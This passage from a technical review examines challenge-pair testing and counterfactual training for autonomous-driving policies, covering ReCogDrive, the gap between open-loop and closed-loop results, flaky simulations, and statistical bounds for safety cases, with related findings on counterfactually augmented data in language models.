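where rᵢ is the plan's reward and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes plans with positive weights more likely and plans with negative weights less likely. If every plan drives into the pedestrian and receives a reward of zero, no plan is better than the average. There is then no gradient, meaning no direction in which to adjust the network.

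To see how often this would happen, they sampled groups of plans for 300 hazardous scenes with the obstacle 1.5 or 2 seconds ahead. With groups of eight, the size used in ReCogDrive's training, only 12.7% of groups contained plans with different rewards. With groups of 32, this rose to 26.3%, but only four of the 300 groups (1.3%) contained a safe plan with an above-average reward. In the other groups whose rewards differed, training would have reinforced unsafe plans. The NAVSIM score depends on a simulated car that follows the plan imperfectly, and this car sometimes missed or only grazed a pedestrian whom the plan itself ran into. When the obstacle was a stationary car, rewards did not differ within any group, whatever its size.

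These figures describe only the start of training, because Theodoridis and colleagues did not run the reinforcement learning. A policy that almost never brakes gives this method very few safe plans to reinforce. Four useful groups might still make such plans slightly more common, which would make later groups more informative. A reward with partial credit for slowing down might also help.

*CounterPlay* (2026) describes another way to supply the missing behaviour, for policies that learn by driving among copies of themselves in simulation. After a failed drive, the method returns to an earlier moment and reruns the same policy in other driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. It then trains the policy on the successful attempts.

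### Did the model learn the rule or the test?

The gain of 41.4 points was measured on new streets, but the obstacles were the same human figures and cars as in training. The model might have learned to brake for those particular figures, or for anything in the middle of the road that has their slightly artificial look. Two further tests address these possibilities.

| Test | Before training | After training | Explanation that the result rules out |
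|---|---|---|---|
| People and cars used in training, on new streets | gain of 0.5 points | gain of 41.4 points | The model memorised the training streets |
| Animals, drawn by the same program | gain of 0.1 points | gain of 28.1 points | The model brakes only for the figures it trained on |
| Real stationary vehicles, with only the speed edited | 6.8% of plans safe | 54.2% of plans safe | The model brakes only for drawn objects |

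The animal test used 291 scenes in which a camel, horse, cow, roe deer or sheep stood across the car's path. The gain was about a third smaller than for people and cars, so part of what the model learned was probably specific to the objects it had seen. However, the same drawing program produced the animals, so the model may still have been reacting to edit artefacts.

The test with real vehicles can show whether training repaired the fault, because it reuses the 308 scenes in which only the stated speed was edited. No training scene had an edited speed, so the edit itself is unlikely to have triggered the braking. The share of safe plans was 6.8% before training and 54.2% after. Because 54.2% is a share rather than an increase, it should be compared only with the 6.8%.

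Memorised figures and edit artefacts are therefore poor explanations of the improvement, but the model may still have learned a cruder rule than the intended one. Every test places something close ahead and makes braking a suitable response, so a model that brakes whenever a large object is near the middle of the picture would do well on all three. On a bend, such an object may be well away from the car's path, so testing harmless twins on new, curved roads would help to distinguish the two rules. The published checks for unnecessary braking use only unedited scenes. The training also taught the model nothing about steering around an obstacle, because the constructed plans never leave the human driver's path.

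### Other counterfactual training for driving

Driving researchers also use "counterfactual" for training data that is not made of challenge pairs. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, changed the car's actions but not the surrounding traffic. They rotated, shortened and added noise to a planner's paths, then used a simulator built from nuScenes recordings to render what the cameras would have seen along the altered paths. On this data, they trained one network to correct the planner's output and another to predict how well each candidate plan would turn out. The system follows the candidate with the best predicted outcome.

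In ten closed-loop scenes with a road user who behaves dangerously, this raised UniAD's driving score from 4.5 to 70.4 and VAD's from 16.0 to 74.7. Two other policies trained on the same altered drives, but without the network that compares plans, scored only 13.5 and 13.1, so the data alone did not produce such gains.

Most of UniAD's improvement came from completing 95.1% of the route instead of 11.4%. Its collision-avoidance score rose only from 76.2 to 76.8, although that score is hard to interpret because failed drives end early and the simulator reports some false collisions. The planners recover better from their own deviations, and the results suggest that they also handle dangerous traffic better. The results do not show whether a planner would change its response if one road user were removed.

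In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to remove shortcuts without editing any scenes. They grouped a planner's internal features into typical contexts, then added modules that estimate and subtract the part of a feature that only reflects its context. They tested this by altering the speed reported to the planner. Halving it raised the average error of the original planner, VAD-tiny, from 0.74 m to 3.80 m, and that of CausalVAD from 0.54 m to 2.84 m.

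The CausalVAD paper concludes that its planner depends less on the car's own motion. CausalVAD's error does increase less in absolute terms, but both planners' errors grew about fivefold. The difference is clearer at an extreme false speed of 100 m/s, where CausalVAD's error is 6.01 m and the other planner's is 18.31 m. Even so, a smaller response to false speeds does not show that CausalVAD responds more to pedestrians.

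### Edited pairs in language models

Experiments with language models give a reason to doubt that training on a few kinds of edit will repair a fault in general, although early results were encouraging. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to reverse the verdict of film reviews with as few changes as possible. A small network trained on 1,700 original reviews classified 79.3% of new originals correctly, but only 55.7% of edited ones. After training on the originals and their edited copies, it classified 81.5% of new originals and 92.0% of edited reviews correctly.

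Training on pairs made the network rely less on words that merely tended to accompany a verdict. "Horror" had been a sign of a bad review and "romantic" of a good one, but the editors left such words in place when they reversed the verdict. The words then appeared equally often in good and bad reviews and no longer predicted the verdict. The benefit also carried over to other kinds of text. On Amazon product reviews, the same network scored 82.7% after training on pairs and 65.9% after training on an equal number of original film reviews.

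Later work on a different task was less favourable. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained a larger model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Training on 8,300 examples that included edited copies worked no better on sentences from new sources than training on 8,300 ordinary examples. The edited set was less varied, with about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences. Training on it also made the model worse at handling irrelevant negations, perhaps because editors had often used "not" to create a contradiction.

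Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that the effect of training on edited pairs depends on the kind of edit. A model trained on pairs with inserted words scored 79.3% on new pairs of that kind, but 67.8% on pairs with replaced words. That was worse than a model trained on ordinary examples, which scored 75.2% on the pairs with replaced words.

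Their explanation is that a pair teaches the model to rely on whatever the editor changed, so a valid cue that stays the same while the answer flips looks like a shortcut. For a simplified linear model with equally strong valid and misleading cues, they prove that training on incomplete edits is worse than using no edits when the edited cues carry less than about 77% of the valid cues' total strength, measured by the squared length of their mean vector. More varied edits improved the results even when the number of examples stayed the same.

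The best pair for a test may not be the best one for training. A tester wants the smallest possible edit, but Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) found in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that looser edits with more natural variety could work better for training than minimal ones made by hand.

ReCogDrive's training set has a similar limitation. Its hazards are all obstacles in the path, while red lights, stop signs and cross traffic stay as they were recorded. The unedited scenes in the mixture probably preserve the model's responses to these other reasons to brake, and the nearly unchanged NAVSIM score is consistent with that. A more direct check would be to change a green light to red and compare the model's responses before and after training.

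### Why a training pair is no longer an independent test

A policy that passes a challenge pair gives evidence for a general claim H, such as "this policy brakes when its path is blocked", only if it would probably have failed had H been false. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(pass | H) / P(pass | not H).

Suppose a policy with the general ability passes 90% of the time and one without it passes 10% of the time. The ratio is 9, so a pass is fairly strong evidence of the ability. After training on such pairs, a policy without the ability may also pass because it has learned the figures, their usual positions or the look of the edit. If this raises its pass rate to 60%, the ratio falls to 1.5, and a pass is only weak evidence. A failure still proves that the plan is wrong, however the policy was trained.

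Theodoridis and colleagues used different drives for training and testing, but their main test still used the same objects, drawing program and rule for placing obstacles as the training set. A more independent test keeps an entire kind of object, editing method or hazard out of training. The results on animals and real vehicles are therefore more informative than the larger gain on familiar figures.

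Developers can also make a test less reliable without training on it, by trying many training recipes and keeping the one that scores best. This is less of a concern for Theodoridis and colleagues' result, because they did not tune their settings. But if a developer responds to the weaker animal result by adding animals to the training set, the next test will need a different kind of obstacle.

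## How far can results from challenge inputs be trusted?

A failure on a sound challenge pair is hard to dismiss. But it is difficult to infer from a set of results how a policy will respond to untested changes, or how a car will behave when it keeps replanning as it drives.

### Changes that nobody tested

Challenge inputs cover only the edits that somebody has thought of. Theodoridis and colleagues inserted three kinds of object, always close to the car and in its path, so a policy could pass all of those pairs and still drive through a red light.

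The choice of originals narrows the test further. Every challenge input lies close to a scene that the policy handled well, so the test leaves out streets that the policy handles badly from the start. It also leaves out the awkward positions that the policy's own mistakes would put the car in. Recorded drives contain few dangerous moments, because human drivers avoid them. Cercola and colleagues searched nuScenes for frames in which a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, and found only a handful. Inserting obstacles fills that gap but introduces its own bias. Theodoridis and colleagues kept a scene only if all three objects fit into it at every past frame, which favours open roads over crowded ones.

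Unusual scenarios are endless, but the behaviours they require, such as emergency braking, are far fewer. If a policy has learned a behaviour in general, testing it on a few kinds of hazard gives some evidence about how it will handle many others. The animal test only partly supports this, because the braking that ReCogDrive learned from people and cars did not fully carry over to animals. Whoever lists the behaviours to test may also leave one out.

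### Several changes at once

Changing one thing at a time makes a failure easy to interpret, but it misses faults that appear only when two changes occur together. Suppose a policy plans to drive 32 m on a clear road by day and 10 m when a pedestrian stands ahead. At night, with nobody there, it again plans 32 m. The policy has passed a must-change pair and a must-not-change pair. If the two changes act independently, it should also plan 10 m for a pedestrian at night. In general, writing L for the planned distance, independence means that

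L(both) − L(original) = [L(pedestrian) − L(original)] + [L(night) − L(original)].

If the policy in fact plans 32 m for the pedestrian at night, the two sides differ by 22 m. This difference is called an interaction, and the tester can find it only by making the scene with both edits.

The number of combinations grows quickly. The 17 kinds of change in *Fail2Drive*, for example, would give 136 combinations of two and 680 of three. Theodoridis and colleagues never combined the objects they inserted.

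A tester can build combinations of changes one step at a time. If the policy passes with the pedestrian inserted, the edited scene is now a rewarded example and can serve as the original for the next edit, such as darkness. Each step changes only one thing, so a failure still has a clear cause. However, edit artefacts can build up over several steps, and nobody can test all the combinations. It makes sense to start with combinations where there is reason to expect an interaction, such as a parked car and a cyclist, where the car forces the ego vehicle towards the cyclist.

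### Reactions that come a moment later

An open-loop test scores a single plan, but a car in traffic replans several times before it reaches a hazard. Suppose a car travels at 8 m/s and a pedestrian stands 20 m ahead. To stop 2 m short, the car must brake at 1.8 m/s². If the policy overlooks the pedestrian at first and reacts half a second later, the car must brake at 2.3 m/s², which is still gentle, but an open-loop test would have recorded the first plan as a collision. After a delay of 1.5 seconds, the car must brake hard, at 5.3 m/s². Open-loop tests are therefore more likely to overstate the danger of a bad first plan when the hazard is distant, because the car has more time to correct it.

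Cercola and colleagues tested whether Alpamayo 1.5 recovers when it can replan. In reconstructions of real drives, they placed a stationary vehicle in the lane 40 m ahead and let the model drive towards it. Frontal collisions rose from about one in four drives without the vehicle to about four in five with it, an increase of 54.2 percentage points (95% interval 33.3 to 75.0). The model had time to react, since braking at no more than 1.4 m/s² would have been enough when it replanned with the vehicle 8 to 24 m ahead. So for this model, the open-loop failures were not just cases where the test missed a later reaction.

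Open-loop tests can also make a policy look too good. Cercola and colleagues compared Alpamayo 1.5 with VaVAM, a policy that plans from video and receives no separate reading of the car's speed. On recorded scenes, VaVAM's planned paths hit the obstacle much less often than Alpamayo's. In the simulator, the two policies collided at the same rate, and VaVAM left the drivable area in most of its drives. Its plans had moved sideways, which the open-loop measure counted as avoidance.

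In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores more broadly. They rebuilt 421 NAVSIM scenes in a simulator, let several policies drive for 4, 8, 12 or 16 seconds, and correlated the results with the policies' open-loop scores. The open-loop scores were informative about four-second drives, which are the length of a single plan, but the correlation fell sharply for longer drives.

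They attribute this to a mismatch between what the policies learn and what driving requires. Training treats each plan as though the car would follow it to the end. In closed loop, the car follows only the first part and then replans, so small errors accumulate and successive plans may contradict each other. Other road users can also respond to the car, and a recording cannot show those responses.

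DiffusionDriveV2, which was trained by reinforcement learning with an open-loop reward, scores higher than DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM. But in eight-second drives in BridgeSim, it scored 29.8 out of 100, compared with 43.3 for DiffusionDrive and 91.1 for the recorded human drivers. It still scored lower than DiffusionDrive when the other vehicles reacted to the car, with 31.9 against 45.3. Some of the loss in performance comes from the simulator's images, since both policies had trained on real ones. Zhao and colleagues could largely correct for that by adjusting the policies' internal features, and they consider the mismatch in objectives the more serious cause.

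This is only indirect evidence about challenge pairs. The correlations come from a few policies and concern overall scores, whereas a pair tests whether a plan responds to one change. A policy's response to a pedestrian might carry over to longer drives better or worse than its overall score does.

### When the two drives diverge

Running both halves of a pair in closed loop captures late reactions and shows whether a small change in the plan affects the outcome of the drive. But the two drives differ minimally only until the policy first acts differently. After that, the car's position, speed and camera images differ too. For example, the edited drive might end in a crash at a junction 200 m beyond the inserted pedestrian. The crash would not have happened without the edit, but it may come from an unrelated weakness in the policy that the original drive happened not to expose.

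The hazard may also never require a response. In a second test, Cercola and colleagues used 38 scenes with a real vehicle ahead. In one version the vehicle kept driving, and in the other it stopped at a place it had passed in the recording. In 11 scenes, the policy's path would have cleared the stopped vehicle without braking. In three others, the ego vehicle never got that far in the control drive. Only the remaining 24 scenes tested braking. Excluding the other 14 was reasonable but can distort a comparison between policies, because a slow policy reaches fewer hazards and so has an easier test.

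Surrounding traffic also complicates the test. If the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, a car that correctly brakes for an inserted pedestrian may be hit from behind by one that would have braked in reality. BridgeSim can instead let the other vehicles respond and keep their distance, which is more realistic, but then the two drives differ in their traffic as well as in the inserted pedestrian.

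Testers can limit these problems by keeping the drives identical until the hazard appears and judging only the encounter with it. They can also start from drives that went well. In the test with the inserted vehicle, Alpamayo 1.5 had driven 18 of the 24 unedited scenes without a frontal collision, but it collided in 13 of those 18 once the vehicle was added. An open-loop comparison when the hazard appears can show whether the policy responded to it, and the closed-loop result shows how well the response worked.

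### When the output changes without an edit

A policy that samples its plans at random, as Alpamayo 1.5 does, may give two different plans for the same scene. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore derive the random seed from the scene's identifier, so that both halves of a pair start from the same noise. This removes one source of difference, but the result then holds only for a single draw. If a policy brakes for a pedestrian in half of its draws, a test with one seed will show only one of the two outcomes. Repeating the pair with several seeds shows how often the policy brakes.

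In closed-loop tests, fixing the random seed may not make runs repeatable. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists other causes of variation in a simulated mobile robot, including the physics engine, floating-point arithmetic, the order in which the computer handles events, and communication delays. Software engineers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail when nothing has changed. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and co-workers found that about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky.

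*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 658 simulated scenarios in which Baidu's Apollo had crashed and reran each one nine times, unchanged, to measure how often the collisions recurred. Each rerun of the full set reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, but only 471 (71.6%) recurred in all nine. In another scenario from the same paper, Apollo crashed in 4 of 20 runs.

If a policy crashes in 20% of runs whether or not the scene is edited, a tester who runs the original and the edited copy once each has a 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 chance of seeing a safe drive followed by a crash. About one pair of runs in six would therefore look like a failure caused by the edit. Choosing originals in which the policy drove safely does not help if it did so by luck.

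Apollo's planning module always gives the same output for the same input, but its plans vary between runs because messages from the other modules reach it at slightly different times, so it rarely receives exactly the same input twice. When Huai and colleagues recorded the messages, rebuilt the inputs and ran the planning module alone, it reproduced the faulty plan for all 658 collisions on every attempt. This removes the timing variation, but it also makes the test open-loop again, because the plan no longer moves the car.

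If the test has to stay in closed loop, it needs repeated runs and a no-edit control, in which the policy drives the original scene again. The tester can attribute a change to the edit only if the edited and original drives differ more than two original drives do. Cercola and colleagues ran this control for the inserted vehicle and found no shift comparable to the 54.2-point one, so chance does not explain their result.

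*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes another safeguard, running each test in more than one simulator and giving priority to results on which the simulators agree. When they agree, the result is less likely to be an accident of timing. But a real fault may receive less attention if only one simulator's graphics or physics reveal it.

### How many scenes a verdict needs

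Yang and colleagues estimated how many frames a tester needs before a result becomes stable. From the 170 frames that all six of their policies could process, they drew random subsets of n frames, 400 times for each size, and measured how much the results varied. They fitted the spread with

sd(n) = a · √(1/n − 1/170),

where the constant a depends on the policy and the measure. The second term is there because a subset containing all 170 frames cannot vary. For frames drawn from a much larger supply, the spread is roughly a/√n, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many frames.

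| Verdict | Frames needed |
|---|---|
| Darkening the image moves the plan more than erasing the pedestrian does | At most 14 for every policy |
| The policy plans a different distance from the human driver | At most 51 for four policies, hundreds to thousands for AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 |
| Seeing the pedestrian changes how safe the plan is | 57 to 1,326, depending on the policy |

The verdict that matters most for safety also requires the most frames, because few frames called for a reaction and the policies reacted weakly. For four policies, the estimated number of frames needed exceeds the 170 available. These estimates come from curves that often fitted poorly, so 1,326 is a rough figure.

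SimLingo has no estimate in the last row because its hazard sensitivity was almost exactly zero. If the true value is zero, no number of frames can show that it differs from zero. A more useful test for such a policy is whether its sensitivity is below the smallest value that would be useful in practice, which takes a finite number of frames.

The amount of testing needed also depends on how testers choose the scenes. Erasing pedestrians from ordinary recordings produces many pairs of scenes in which the car had no need to react to the pedestrian. Placing an obstacle in the car's path makes a reaction necessary in every pair, so testers learn more from each one.

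### Does a result hold in another city?

Yang and colleagues used 88 frames from Boston to make seven predictions about the policies in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. They fixed the predictions before computing any results from the 148 Singapore frames. The test covers only five policies because the researchers replaced the sixth, Alpamayo R1, with Alpamayo 1.5 and measured the new model in both cities together.

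Four predictions held. Darkening the image again shifted every policy's plans more than erasing the pedestrian did, and SimLingo again collided most often. The policies ranked in nearly the same order by planned distance as before, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Their order by specificity, which measures how little a plan shifts when nothing requires it to, just reached the required correlation of 0.60.

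The predictions about exact values were less successful. Yang and colleagues predicted that more than 70% of the measured values would stay within the intervals estimated in Boston, but only 60% did. They also predicted that the upper confidence limit for hazard sensitivity would stay below 0.15, but it reached 0.18 and 0.20 for two policies. For the directions in which plans move, the result was the opposite of what they predicted.

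A tester can therefore rely more on a clear verdict than on a numerical result when moving to a new city. The evidence on the order of policies is weaker than it appears. The specificity prediction required a correlation of at least 0.60 and SimLingo in last place. Of the 120 possible orders of five policies, 11 meet both conditions, so a random order would have succeeded about 9% of the time.

We can judge the correlation of 0.83 between specificity in Boston and clearance from pedestrians in Singapore the same way. Of the 720 possible orders of six policies, 21 match a given order at least that well, so a single measure would reach 0.83 by chance about 3% of the time. But Yang and colleagues compared several measures, and specificity had the strongest correlation. With five independent measures, the chance that at least one would reach 0.83 is about 14%. Yang and colleagues present the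 comparison as exploratory.

Two measures that use no edited scenes did almost as well as the edited scenes, which scored 0.83. The rate of planned collisions scored 0.81, and the share of scenes in which a policy came within 1.5 seconds of a pedestrian scored 0.77. The gap between 0.83 and 0.77 is no larger than the effect of swapping two neighbouring policies in an otherwise perfect ranking, so results from six policies cannot show that editing scenes improves the prediction. They do suggest that measures focused on pedestrians predict better than general scores, since the NAVSIM score reached only 0.09 and the open-loop error 0.43, but that also needs testing on more policies.

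Yang and colleagues see the edited pairs as supplementing the simpler measures by explaining their results, such as whether a policy has a low collision rate because its plans are short or because it responds to people.

### What a pass rate could add to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Yang and colleagues note that safety cases for self-driving cars still rely on miles driven in the area where the cars will operate. Challenge pairs could support a narrower claim within a safety case, such as that the policy rarely fails to brake for a pedestrian standing in its lane by day.

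Suppose a policy passes all of n independent pairs of this kind. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, we can reject any p for which this probability is below 0.05. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = −3.00.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. With 300 passes and no failures, the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% requires 3,000 passes and no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 pairs. Theodoridis and colleagues used the same rule to check their editing. They inspected 100 edited views, found no object wrongly hidden or visible, and concluded that fewer than 3% of such views contain that error.

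The 3/n rule applies only if the pairs are independent, and edited copies of one scene are not. The NAVSIM part of the test by Theodoridis and colleagues has twelve edited copies of each of 3,228 scenes (three objects at four distances), or 38,736 in total. If a policy passed them all, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.008% if n is the number of edited scenes, but 0.09% if n is the number of original ones. The larger figure is easier to defend, because the twelve copies share a street, a speed and most of the picture. Even 0.09% is too low if several scenes come from the same drive.

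The bound also applies only to the population from which the tester drew the pairs at random. Three hundred passes with standing pedestrians by day give no bound for cyclists or for pedestrians at night. The bound may not hold in another city either, since the values shifted between Boston and Singapore. If the developer has trained on similar pairs, the bound may hold only for pairs that resemble the training set.

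The risk a hazard poses on the road, measured in expected failures per kilometre, is the number of encounters per kilometre multiplied by the probability that the policy fails in an encounter. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the car's path once every 100,000 km and the policy fails in at most 1% of such encounters. That hazard then causes, on average, at most one failure every 10 million km. Challenge pairs can help estimate the failure probability if a policy that passes the test also avoids the collision when it drives the car. The encounter rate has to come from records of ordinary driving, because the testers decide how many hazards the test contains.
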